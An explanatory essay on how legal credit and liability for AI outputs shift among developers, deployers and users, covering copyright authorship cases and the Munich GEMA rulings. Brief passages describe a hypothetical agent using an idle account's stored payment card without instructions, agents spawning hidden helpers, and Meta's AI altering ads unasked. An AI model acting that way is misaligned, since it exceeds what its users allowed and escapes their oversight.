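# How credit and blame shift between AI developers and users as user input shrinks

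## Developers, users and the kinds of responsibility the law assigns

Responsibility for what an AI system produces includes credit, which means owning the result and being recognized for it, and blame, which means paying for the harm it does. With ordinary tools, both go to the user. Someone who types a letter on a word processor, rather than the software company, owns the copyright and is liable for any libel in it. Generative AI, which produces text, images and code from a short request, weakens the case for that rule because the user may have contributed very little. AI agents, which plan and take actions with software tools, weaken it further. Courts have few rules written for this situation, so they mostly apply older tests from copyright, products liability (the law on harm from defective goods) and agency law (the law on people who act on behalf of others).

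### The parties

Disputes over AI involve up to four kinds of party. The developer is the company that trains an AI model or builds the system around it. The deployer is a business that offers or runs the developer's system for its own purposes, such as a bank that puts a chatbot on its website. The user gives the system a task or a prompt. A third party is anyone else who suffers harm. One company can be both developer and deployer, and several deployers may adapt a model in turn before it reaches a user (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*). The European Union's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and the business that uses the system a "deployer", while Reed and colleagues call that business the "user".

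Developers, deployers and users know different things. Developers know the limits and failure modes of their models but not what people will do with them. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable, but they adapt the model to the setting where the harm occurs. Users know their own purposes best but may not know about faults introduced by developers or deployers. Reed and colleagues conclude that a regulator who puts every duty on one party makes that party liable for matters outside its knowledge and control.

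New York City, for example, launched its MyCity chatbot to advise people on running a business. Farrar (2026) reports in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that the chatbot told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. Nobody at City Hall had written these wrong answers. The city was the deployer, the business owners were users, and a waiter whose employer followed the advice would be a third party.

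Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, their study of mock jurors, that developers and deployers can settle their shares of a loss by contract, since both are usually companies with lawyers. Third parties such as the waiter, who has no contract with either, depend on tort law, which compensates people for wrongs whether or not they had an agreement with the wrongdoer.

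### What a user contributes

User input can mean giving instructions, making creative choices, supervising the system while it works, or having the power to stop it. These often decline together, but a user can lose one and keep another.

When someone gives a task to an AI agent, the user sets the goal, and the agent chooses the means and changes them as new information comes in. The user's instructions can be firm about the goal and still leave every other choice, including the creative ones, to the agent.

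A user can have the power to stop an AI agent without closely supervising it, as the five user roles in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) show. The paper illustrates each role with the same request to an agent, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and can take over the agent's work at any moment. A consultant gives feedback but can no longer take over directly. An approver hears from the agent only when it needs something such as a password or a signature on a consequential step. An observer can read the activity logs but has no control except an emergency off-switch.

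The model and its tools are the same in all five versions, so Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately from how capable the agent is. A user may therefore contribute little because of the developer's design, which matters for blame. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal argument about tracing fault through AI systems, considers an agent that starts helper agents out of the user's sight. It argues that if the developer's design prevents the user from watching the helpers, the user's failure to step in cannot excuse the developer, who could have foreseen that failure.

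*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, describes how people use the company's programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session people did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They had stopped checking each step but intervened more often when something looked wrong. These figures come from one product used mainly by programmers, so they may not carry over to other trades.

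Formal approval also does not prove that a user paid much attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action, but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits. Most of the single actions are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. Still, a court that treated every click as a considered decision would credit users with more supervision than many of them exercise. Since August 2026, an automated check has replaced those clicks by default on most of the product's subscription plans, so the developer now provides a kind of input that used to come from the user.

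### Questions that courts keep apart

"Who is responsible?" runs together several legal questions, and a single case can have a different answer to each:

- Who is the author, and so the first candidate to own the work?
- Who did the unlawful act, such as making an infringing copy or publishing a falsehood?
- Whose carelessness, or whose defective product, caused the harm?
- Who must answer for an act that somebody else committed?
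- How do those at fault divide the damages?

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for AI agents, gives the example of a café owner who leaves a cellar hatch open while restocking, and a customer falls in. The owner should have foreseen the danger and closed the hatch. Foreseeability is a problem with AI agents because a developer or user can argue that no reasonable person would have predicted what the agent did.

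Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. If a dog bites a passer-by, for example, the owner must pay even if they took every sensible precaution. Product liability focuses on the goods. If a portable charger catches fire in normal use, the manufacturer is liable unless it can prove that the charger was not defective when it left the manufacturer's control.

Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that someone else committed. If an electrician wires a house badly and causes a fire, the homeowner can recover damages from the electrician's employer, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The employer is liable because it controls how the electrician works. Calling an AI system an agent does not make it a legal agent, which is a person who acts for another (the principal) under the principal's control.

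Comparative fault divides damages according to each party's share of the fault. Suppose the customer at the café was looking at a phone, and a delivery driver had moved the warning sign away from the hatch. The injury costs $100,000. A jury assigns 10% of the fault to the customer, 60% to the café and 30% to the delivery firm. The customer bears 10% of the loss and can recover the other $90,000.

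Who pays the $90,000 depends on a further rule. Under several liability, the café owes $60,000 and the delivery firm $30,000, so if the delivery firm is bankrupt, the customer loses that $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the customer may collect the full $90,000 from either one. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a defendant with 1% of the fault has to pay $99,000 because it has more money than the defendant with 98%. Contributory negligence, at the opposite extreme, bars the customer from recovering anything because of that careless glance at the phone. Many US states compromise by switching from one outcome to the other at 50% or 51% of the fault.

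All these percentages must fall on people or companies, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault or pay compensation. In certain discrimination suits, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions directs courts to allocate fault among developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

### One shop, four ways to advertise

Suppose a shop owner advertises with an AI system. In the first step, the owner dictates the words and layout, and the system does roughly the work of a typesetter. In the second, the owner types a one-line prompt and publishes the result. In the third, the owner tells an AI agent to "increase sales", and the agent writes the advertisements, buys the space and publishes them. In the fourth, the agent acts without instructions from any user. It might, for example, find an idle account with a payment card on file and start a campaign.

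| Step | Instructions | Creative choices | Supervision | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact words and layout | All the owner's | Owner sees every version | Owner can decline to publish |
| 2 | One line | Accept or reject the result | Owner reads the advertisement once | Owner can decline to publish |
| 3 | A goal | None | Owner may read reports afterwards | Owner can switch the agent off |
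| 4 | None | None | None until the owner notices | Only after the owner notices |

The company that built the system is the developer. If an advertising platform runs another company's model, the platform is the deployer. The third parties include a photographer whose picture the advertisement copies, or a rival shop that it describes falsely.

The later steps are close to commercial practice. Step 3 matches the aim that Meta's chief executive described for the company's advertising system in Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*. A business would state its objective, say what it will pay and connect a bank account, and Meta would deliver the results.

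The clothing brand Snag Tights had an experience close to step 4. Its chief executive, Brie Read, said that Meta's AI tools had altered the brand's advertisements without its knowledge, according to Marketing Brew's *Meta’s AI push has made its way into ad creative* (2026). The brand told its customers on Facebook that any advertisement with a "strange AI sheen" was not its work. Unlike the owner in step 4, Snag had made the original advertisements. Meta's terms still make the advertiser responsible for reviewing what the AI produces, although several advertising agencies complained of a bug that switched the AI settings back on, according to The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools*. Terms like these can leave a user with the blame for a change they contributed nothing to, but they do not bind the photographer or the rival shop, who never agreed to them.

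### The simple hypothesis and its weak points

A simple hypothesis is that credit and blame both pass to the developer as user input falls. Both would belong entirely to the shop owner in step 1 and entirely to the developer in step 4. The reasoning is that somebody's choices produced the advertisement, and if they were not the owner's, they must have been the developer's.

The idea that blame shifts towards developers as user input shrinks has some support in how people treat ordinary machines. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) observes that people usually hold the operator responsible, and sometimes turn to the manufacturer when the machine departs from its specification. One difficulty in applying this to AI is that an agent told to "increase sales" has hardly any specification to depart from. Following the same intuition, Interface proposes that liability stay largely with users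 of closely supervised agents and move towards developers as the agents become more autonomous.

Even so, Interface warns against applying "less control, less liability" uncritically. Users who expected to escape liability might hand their affairs to highly autonomous agents without much care. The owner in step 3 still chose to delegate.

The kind of input may also matter more than the amount. *Operational Agency* puts most of the liability on the developer when the user is naive. It accepts that a malicious prompt can shift liability back to the user, though the developer may still be liable for a tool so easy to exploit. Since a malicious prompt can be a single line, two shop owners in step 2 could type equally little and deserve quite different treatment.

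English law fits the hypothesis rather badly. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal panel, issued a statement on non-deliberate harms from AI. Its consultation draft, as summarised in CMS's *UKJT consultation*, defined AI partly by the user's limited ability to control the output, which would make developers the usual defendants if blame followed control. But according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the final statement concludes that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the chain, and that businesses cannot escape responsibility because a chatbot produced the false information. When the user is not to blame, responsibility may well fall on the business that deployed the AI rather than on its developer.

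The law can also assign blame for an AI's output without giving anyone credit for it. US copyright generally requires a human author, and the law firm Baker McKenzie explains that when an agent writes software on its own from high-level prompts, there may be no human-authored expression to protect. By the same reasoning, the advertisement in step 3 might belong to neither the owner nor the developer, and competitors could then copy it freely. The rival shop that it defames would still look for someone to sue, and a California statute bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

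The rival may still recover nothing under that statute. The statute preserves arguments about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, so the developer and the owner can each argue that they took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the advertisement. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that if nobody has enough control over a machine to answer for it, society must either ban the machine or accept that no one is responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, whose actions neither the developer nor the prompting user can predict.

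The argument seems too broad as a claim about law in general, since strict and vicarious liability exist to hold people liable even when they weren't careless. It is stronger for negligence, because the third party bears the loss if everyone took reasonable care or nobody could have foreseen the harm. Jurors may add to that loss. When Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 mock jurors to apportion fault, 36% assigned some to the AI system, and once they learned that it could bear none, they often shifted part of that blame to the user or the victim.

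## Who is the author when the program does most of the work

Users own what they make with ordinary software, but American courts have discussed an exception, the lion's share test, for programs that leave the user almost nothing to do. The test is the closest US copyright law comes to a rule that credit passes to the developer as user input shrinks. The company that owned the program lost in all three leading cases.

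### The lion's share test

The test comes from *Torah Soft Ltd. v. Drosnin* (2001), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York over a best-selling book about hidden prophecies in the Hebrew Bible. Torah Soft sold a program that searched the Bible for words spelled by evenly spaced letters. A user who typed "Yitzhak Rabin" would find the name once, with 4,772 letters between each letter and the next. The program then arranged the text in a grid, like a crossword, so the user could look for other phrases crossing the name. Michael Drosnin, a journalist, printed about 100 of these grids in *The Bible Code* without permission.

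Drosnin argued that he was the author of the grids because he had chosen the search terms. The judge disagreed. She wrote that users of computer art programs often supply "the lion's share of the creativity", but that Drosnin's role was "marginal" because he had typed only a word or a short phrase, which was too little to count as original, and the program had done the rest.

The judge ruled that Drosnin was not the author of the grids, but Torah Soft still lost because the grids were not copyrightable. She found nothing original in the program or its database that had carried over into them. The Bible is in the public domain. The company had replaced letters in the names of God with symbols so that users could delete text without breaking religious law, but she considered those changes functional and trivial. The search algorithm was a method of operation, which copyright does not cover,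 and other programs already used the grid layout.

Users of Design Data's program SDS/2 contribute more. They enter data about a steel structure, and the program applies building and engineering codes to produce drawings and models of the parts. Unigate, a California company, sold drawings that a Chinese contractor had made with an unauthorized copy of the program. In *Design Data Corporation v. Unigate Enterprise, Inc* (2017), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit noted that some authorities would extend a program's copyright to its output if the program does most of the work. The court assumed, "without deciding", that these authorities were right. Design Data still lost its claim to the drawings because it had offered no evidence of how much of the work was the program's and how much was the user's. It could continue suing Unigate for downloading the program itself.

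A year later, a company called Rearden tried the same argument against several film studios. Its program, MOVA Contour, records an actor's face and turns the recording into a moving three-dimensional model, which animators can fit onto another face. Disney used it to give the Beast in *Beauty and the Beast* the expressions of the actor Dan Stevens. Rearden said that the program created the models by itself, after the actors and directors had finished their work.

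In *Rearden LLC et al v. The Walt Disney Company et al* (2018), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found Rearden's claim to copyright in its program's output implausible and dismissed it. He reasoned that all programs turn inputs into outputs, so a great deal of processing can't be enough. Rearden had to show that its program supplied the lion's share of the creativity, but in its complaint it repeatedly described how faithfully the program reproduced the actors' performances. Rearden sued again over the character Thanos, relying on Disney's earlier statement that the directors supplied most of the creativity. In *Rearden LLC v. TWDC Enterprises 18 Corp* (2023), the same judge pointed out that this was the opposite of what Rearden needed to allege.

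The change from "work" to "creativity" matters a lot for generative AI. A program for drawing steel beams can do nearly all the work without making any creative choice that copyright would protect. An image generator makes such choices, or at least produces pictures that would count as creative if a person had drawn them. A one-line prompt also resembles Drosnin's search term much more than Stevens's performance. So an AI developer seems to have a better claim under this test than any of the companies that lost.

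The developer's claim to authorship is still weak. The judge in *Torah Soft* looked for the toolmaker's own original expression in the output, and no one at an AI developer draws the picture or decides what will be in it. She also treated the grids as fixed in the program because the same search always produced the same grid, but image generators usually produce a different picture each time, even for the same prompt.

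A developer could reply that its creative choices in coding and training shape every output. Lemley (2024), in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, notes that the Congressional Research Service has suggested these choices might give an AI's creator a stronger claim to its output than a camera manufacturer has to photographs. But it is hard to identify choices that influence millions of pictures as the expression in any one of them.

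### Why the credit does not pass to the developer

The larger obstacle for developers is that US copyright requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, challenged this requirement by applying to register a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He listed his "Creativity Machine" as the sole author, according to Reed Smith's *DOJ Files SCOTUS Brief Opposing Thaler's Bid*. The Copyright Office refused, and in 2023 a federal judge upheld the refusal, calling human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright", as the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* reports.

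The federal appeals court in Washington agreed in 2025, based on the wording of the Copyright Act. *Who Owns What Technology Creates?*, by the lawyers Boderone and Stein, goes through the court's reasons. The Act measures copyright by the author's lifespan and provides for the author's heirs. It protects unpublished works whatever the author's nationality, and it defines joint authors by what they intended. A machine has no lifespan, heirs, nationality or intentions. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools that authors use. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*).

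Lemley finds the human-author rule a bit hard to reconcile with the law's treatment of corporations, which can be authors when their employees create something. The difference may be that a human employee created the work. If so, a developer whose model made a picture can't claim authorship on the same basis.

*Thaler* leaves open how much a person must contribute to be the author of a work made with AI. Thaler had named no human author, so the appeals court did not have to decide that question, and it declined to. The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case also sets no precedent.

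The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that with current technology, prompts alone do not make the user an author. As Boderone and Stein summarize the reasoning, a prompt conveys ideas, which copyright does not protect, and the AI system determines how to express them. Prompts "do not appear to adequately determine the expressive elements produced". The Office had earlier compared a user to someone who commissions a painting and may describe it in detail but does not paint it.

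A user can still own part of the result by doing more than prompting. Copyright can cover a creative arrangement of AI-generated pieces, or changes that are original enough by themselves. Mills reports that the U.S. Copyright Office protected the human-selected text and arrangement of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not its AI-generated images. The Office has registered hundreds of works that include some AI-generated material.

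Under copyright law, users lose credit as their input shrinks, but developers do not gain it. If a prompt gives the user too little control over a picture to be its author, the developer, who never saw the prompt, has even less control over that picture. In the United States, usually nobody owns the output and anyone may copy it.

### Is prompting a kind of authorship?

Jason Allen wants a court to reject the Copyright Office's view. He used more than 600 prompts in the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, and the picture won first place at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He applied for copyright that September without disclosing that he had used AI, but the Office already knew about the picture from publicity about the prize, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship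 Stance in the Midjourney Case*. The Office refused him three times, and he sued in September 2024.

Allen's best argument compares AI image-making to photography. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court held that a photographer could be the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde, even though a machine had made the image. Allen says that Midjourney is a tool like a camera, and that the law requires only a "spark of creativity", a standard that hundreds of rounds of revision easily meet. He also complains that the Copyright Office is inconsistent, since it registers pictures from cameras and phones. He argues that if he cannot own his picture, nobody can own any work made with AI, which would defeat copyright's purpose of encouraging people to create.

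The reply to the comparison with photography is that the photographer in *Sarony* posed Oscar Wilde and arranged the costume and light before the camera recorded them, whereas Midjourney fills in those details itself. Allen could reject a version and ask for another, but in the Copyright Office's view he was still like a client instructing a painter.

This reply seems right for a single short prompt. It is less convincing after 600 prompts, because photographers don't choose every detail either. A street photographer may take hundreds of frames of strangers and keep the one in which the light happened to fall well, and copyright protects that frame. The Office's distinction depends on how far the user can predict and direct the result, which is a matter of degree and changes with the technology. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Office's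 own report gives the example of tools that let users select and place individual elements of a work.

The court in Colorado could decide the case without settling any of this. The Office argues that a user has to limit the claim to his own contributions, and Lemley observes that its final refusal came because Allen would not give up his claim to the parts the AI had made. On January 16, 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office asked the court to rule in its favor in its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Both sides have finished their written arguments, but the court had not ruled when Boderone and Stein described the case in 2026.

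Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has also defended the AI developer Stability AI in copyright suits, expects creativity to consist increasingly of asking the right questions while AI answers them. Copyright has traditionally rewarded the answers. He argues that if copyright protects nothing made with AI, it will become irrelevant as more creative work involves AI. He therefore considers a middle course in which the user owns something if the prompts show enough creative choice.

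But Lemley also thinks current law is badly suited to protecting what users contribute through prompts. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, and most of what a user puts into a prompt is an idea. Infringement would also be hard to prove, because courts normally infer copying when two works look alike. Two shops could each ask for a corgi in a yellow raincoat and get nearly the same picture without either having seen the other's prompt, so the likeness would be weak evidence that anyone had copied the part the user created. Any copyright based on prompts would probably be what Lemley calls "thin", and might not cover what makes the picture valuable.

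Scholars disagree about who should own the output. In Lemley's survey, some regard AI as a tool like Photoshop, so the user is the author as usual, and others would give the work to the company that owns or deploys the AI. A few would recognize the AI itself as the author. Several would leave the work in the public domain, roughly where the Copyright Office has left Allen's picture.

### The British rule on "arrangements"

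British law provides an owner when a work has no human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Protection lasts 50 years from the work's creation.

The main case is *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), about a coin-operated pool game called Pocket Money. The player turned a knob to aim the cue and pressed a button to shoot, and the program assembled each picture on the screen from stored images of the table, balls and cue. The judge held that if these pictures were computer-generated, their author was Nova's programmer, Mr. Jones, who had designed the images, written the program and set the rules for combining them. The judge found that the player was not an author, even though his shots affected the pictures, because he had contributed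 no artistic skill or labor and made none of the arrangements for creating them.

The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *All he has done is to play the game* (2021) reads the case as giving a game's publisher or developer all of its output, including recordings of professional players. On that reading, Britain has the rule that the lion's share test only suggests. Nova still lost, because its rivals had taken only general ideas from the game.

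The UK Government takes a different view of generative AI, stating in its report that when a general-purpose AI responds to a prompt, the author will "usually" be the person who entered it. The two positions are compatible if authorship depends on who arranged for the particular picture to exist. Mr. Jones had drawn the cue in every position it could take, so the player could only call up pictures that Jones had prepared. The developer of an image generator has not prepared the picture of a corgi in a raincoat that a user requests. No court has tested this, however, and Lemley writes that the person making the arrangements is "presumably but not necessarily" the user.

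A deeper problem is that section 9(3) covers only original works, and courts now define originality as the author's own intellectual creation, showing a personal touch. A work with no human author seems unable to meet that definition. The government thinks a court would probably find a way to apply the section, since Parliament clearly meant it to have an effect, but admits that nobody knows how.

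The government now proposes to abolish this protection unless evidence of its value emerges. It found little sign that anyone uses the protection, and 78% of online survey respondents who answered the relevant questions opposed keeping it. Works that people create with AI assistance would keep ordinary copyright. Britain also protects films and sound recordings whether or not they involve human creativity, so someone could still own the recording of an AI-generated song. In October 2026, the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote to a minister that the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it intended to take on AI and copyright (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

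### China: the same requirement, different results

Chinese law has no special rule for computer-generated works, so courts decide whether the user contributed enough to be the author. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a man after the defendant took a picture he had made with an AI tool and posted online. According to the UK Government, the court held that he had determined certain details of the picture through his prompts. In another case, the user had also edited the picture with ordinary software, and two businesses had to pay compensation for using it.

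A court in Zhangjiagang, in Jiangsu province, decided the other way in a dispute over Midjourney pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair. It refused the designer copyright because he could not reproduce the process he had used to make the pictures, or provide records showing that his own original choices had shaped the result.

These decisions conflict less than they seem to, because both courts asked whether the user's choices showed in the picture. The user in Beijing persuaded the court that his did. But that court was also willing to find authorship in prompts, which the US Copyright Office is not, so Allen might have had a good chance in Beijing.

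### What a developer's terms can transfer

Many users assume that they own what an AI system makes for them because the developer's terms of service promise it. OpenAI's terms of January 2024, which Lemley quotes, assigned to the user all of the company's "right, title and interest, if any" in the output. The words "if any" matter because an assignment transfers only rights that the developer already has. If the developer has no copyright in a picture, the clause gives the user none.

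Such a clause is still worth having. If a court decided that the developer owned some output, perhaps under section 9(3), the clause would transfer the copyright to the user, and the developer could not later demand a royalty. OpenAI told the UK Government that abolishing the British protection would not affect the company, because it does not claim copyright in outputs.

The clause gives the user no power over a competitor who copies the picture, because the competitor never agreed to the terms and there may be no copyright to infringe. Nor can it transfer rights that belong to someone else. If the picture reproduces part of a photograph, the photographer keeps the copyright in that part, whatever the developer has promised. (Who must pay for the copying is a question of liability, with its own tests.)

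Boderone and Stein suggest that businesses without copyright rely on trade secrets or contracts. This could work for code that a company keeps to itself, but it does little to protect an advertisement, which has to be shown to the public.

### Who owns the shop's advertisements

The shop owner from the earlier example would get different answers in the United States and Britain.

| Step | United States | United Kingdom, while section 9(3) remains |
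|---|---|---|
| 1: owner dictates words and layout | Owner | Owner |
| 2: owner types one line | Nobody, apart from anything the owner adds or arranges | Probably the owner |
| 3: owner tells an agent to "increase sales" | Nobody | Unclear: owner, developer or advertising platform |

In step 1 the owner is the author in the ordinary way, provided that the text is more than a short phrase.

In step 2, a rival shop in the United States could copy the generated picture. The owner could gain some protection by writing the headline and combining it with several pictures in an original layout. The rival could then still copy each picture, but not the headline or the layout. To register the advertisement, the owner would have to disclose the AI-generated parts and describe the human contribution, so keeping the prompts and drafts is sensible. In China, the same records might help show that the owner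 chose the details, although a one-line prompt gives little evidence of such choices.

Step 3 is easy in the United States. The owner neither asked for an advertisement nor chose what it would look like, and the prompt *increase sales* conveys little more than an idea. The developer made no choices about this advertisement either.

In Britain, the owner might argue that they made the necessary arrangements by paying for the campaign and connecting the shop's account. The developer could answer that the owner resembles the player in *Nova*, who set the machine going and contributed nothing artistic. The owner would then point out that the developer, unlike Mr. Jones, prepared none of the pictures. An advertising platform that set up the agent for this purpose might have a better claim than either. If a court chose the developer, there would be a copyright for the assignment clause to transfer,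 and the owner would get it.

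## Who answers for an infringing or false output

Regardless of who owns the shop's advertisement, it may copy a photographer's picture or make a false claim about a rival shop's prices. The photographer or the rival must show who acted unlawfully before collecting any money. When an AI model produced the picture or the claim, the user and the developer can each blame the other, and courts in the United States and Germany have begun to reach different conclusions about who is liable.

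### Who makes the copy

A person who copies a protected picture infringes US copyright even if they thought it was free to use. But appeals courts generally require volitional conduct, meaning the defendant's own act must have caused the copy. Despite its name, the test concerns causation more than intent. It protects companies whose machines make copies on other people's orders.

The leading case is *Cartoon Network v. Cablevision* (2008). Cablevision, a cable television company, let customers record programs on its own hard drives instead of on a box at home. The customer picked a program with the remote control, and Cablevision's system recorded it automatically. Television networks and film studios sued the company for making the copies, but the federal appeals court in New York held that the customers made them. The judges compared the system to a copy shop, where an employee who copies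 a book at a customer's request makes the copy, but a customer who presses the button on the shop's machine makes it himself, because the machine copies automatically on command.

Cablevision had also decided which channels customers could record from. The judges thought this brought it closer to the copying than a copy shop's owner is, but still not close enough to count as the one making the copies. Unlike with its video-on-demand service, the company did not choose the individual programs.

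In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), VHT, which photographs houses for real estate agents, sued the property website Zillow for using its photographs without permission. To decide liability, the federal appeals court in San Francisco asked whether Zillow had controlled the copying beyond running its website, selected the photographs, or instigated the copying. Agents and brokers had sent most of the photographs through automatic feeds and had vouched for the rights, so Zillow had not directly infringed the copyright in those. It was liable for 3,921 photographs that its staff had selected and tagged for search on its home-design pages.

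Justice Antonin Scalia drew the same distinction in a 2014 dissent about the television service Aereo. He wrote that video-on-demand services respond automatically to their customers, as photocopiers do, but "choose the content."

A generative model is hard to place in this scheme. The user describes a picture and leaves the rest to the system, much as a customer leaves the copying to a copy shop employee, except that no employee is involved. Suppose a user asks for a corgi in a yellow raincoat and gets a near copy of a real photograph. Cablevision's customers knew which program they were recording, but this user has never seen the photograph and chose very little of what is in it. The developer chose the training data, but probably in bulk, as millions of pictures, which is more like choosing channels than tagging photographs by hand. A court that applied the test strictly might find that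 neither the user nor the developer made the copy.

A court could avoid that odd result by treating the developer's training choices as selection. The developer's position is much better if the user names the work. Someone who asks for the lyrics of a particular song has picked it out just as Cablevision's customers picked out a program. An American court might well decide that the user made the copy, although a court in Munich decided the opposite.

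### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over nine song lyrics, including Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song, or for the chorus and then the first and second verses. ChatGPT answered without searching the web, so the words came from the model. Some answers mixed real lines with invented ones.

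According to Taylor Wessing (2025), OpenAI argued that users are responsible for a model's output because the model produces it only in response to a prompt. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) rejected this argument and ruled mostly for GEMA. Its reasons are in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025).

To decide who is responsible for copying, German courts ask who had control over the act, a test they take from criminal law. The Munich court found that OpenAI had control because it had chosen the lyrics as training data and trained the models on them. OpenAI had also designed the models' architecture, so it was responsible for their having memorized the songs. The court did not treat the user as the copier, because the prompts were simple and set off the copying without dictating the content of the answers.

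Germany's highest civil court has taken a similar approach to *Cablevision*, treating people who use internet radio recorders, services that record songs from online stations on request, as the makers of the recordings. OpenAI argued that its models were likewise only equipment. The Munich court replied that the models are not recording devices, because OpenAI had decisively shaped their content. This distinction seems fair, since a radio recorder copies a broadcast from elsewhere, while OpenAI's models already contained the lyrics before the user entered a prompt.

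The court's reasoning depends on memorization, which a claimant has to prove. A week earlier, the High Court in London had found no evidence that Stability AI's image model had memorized any of Getty Images' copyright works, as Taylor Wessing notes. Memorization was easier for GEMA to prove because long stretches of a song are unlikely to reappear by chance. The court also found infringement in short passages, including a 25-word chorus and 15 words of "Männer", even though invented text surrounded them.

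If the court had held the users responsible for the copying, the songwriters might have had nobody to sue. German law lets private individuals make some copies for their own use. The court refused OpenAI this exception because a company is not a private individual, but some users could perhaps have relied on it.

The court found that OpenAI had committed a second infringement by making the lyrics available to the public, since anyone with an internet connection could retrieve them. This finding did not depend on who triggered the output. OpenAI made the lyrics available itself, unlike a hosting platform, which stores what other people upload.

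The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose its revenue from them and pay damages. Each breach of the order could cost up to €250,000 (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). OpenAI disagreed with the ruling and told Euronews (2025) that it covered only "a limited set of lyrics". The ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 (MME, 2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

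### When the user provokes the output

The Munich court left developers one exception, writing that control over the copying may pass to the user if the user provokes the output. GEMA's questions were so simple that the court did not need to explain what provoking would involve.

On July 31, 2026, the same court ruled for GEMA in a second case, against Suno, whose music generator had produced songs very similar to "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and four others. GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered the complete original lyrics, the title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices". They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 times for "Big in Japan", but only four times for "Mambo No. 5". GEMA said it then chose the outputs that showed the copying most strikingly.

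LG München I (2026) held that entering a song's lyrics and repeating the same prompt was not provocation, though it looks a lot like it. The lyrics contained no information about melody, harmony or rhythm, and GEMA was suing over the music. Repeating the prompt did not steer the result either, because an identical prompt leaves the model with the same possible outputs and the same odds for each. The court contrasted this with a user who keeps revising the prompt to push the output in a particular direction.

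The point about repetition seems right. Rolling a die 176 times does not put a six on it. The repetition suggests that close copies of some songs were rare, but the court thought this made little difference for a service with 2.2 million visitors in one month. It also noted that YouTube tutorials teach people to make cover versions this way, so GEMA had only done what ordinary users do.

Jason Allen also revised a prompt again and again to make the picture he is trying to register in the United States. Under the Munich approach, a user who works this way could be blamed if the picture turned out to copy someone else's. The user could also get credit, since a German decision published by Gesetze Bayern (2026) allows a user copyright when their creative input dominates the output. The tests for blame and credit match better in Germany than in the United States, where a user may contribute too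 little to be the author of a picture and still count as the person who did the copying.

OpenAI makes a version of the provocation argument in New York, where *The New York Times* sued it and Microsoft in December 2023. The newspaper's complaint included 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles. OpenAI responded that the *Times* had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products", had needed tens of thousands of attempts, and had used deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use. Many of these prompts contained the opening of an article, which the model then continued.

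Under the Munich court's reasoning, the number of attempts would not help OpenAI unless the *Times* had kept adjusting its prompts. Pasting in the opening of an article is closer to provocation than asking for a song by name, but the model still supplied the words that came next, much as Suno supplied the tune. OpenAI argues more convincingly that real customers do not behave like this, since a reader who can paste in the opening usually has the article already. That argument is more relevant to how much the copying harms the newspaper, and so to whether it was fair use, than to who made the copy.

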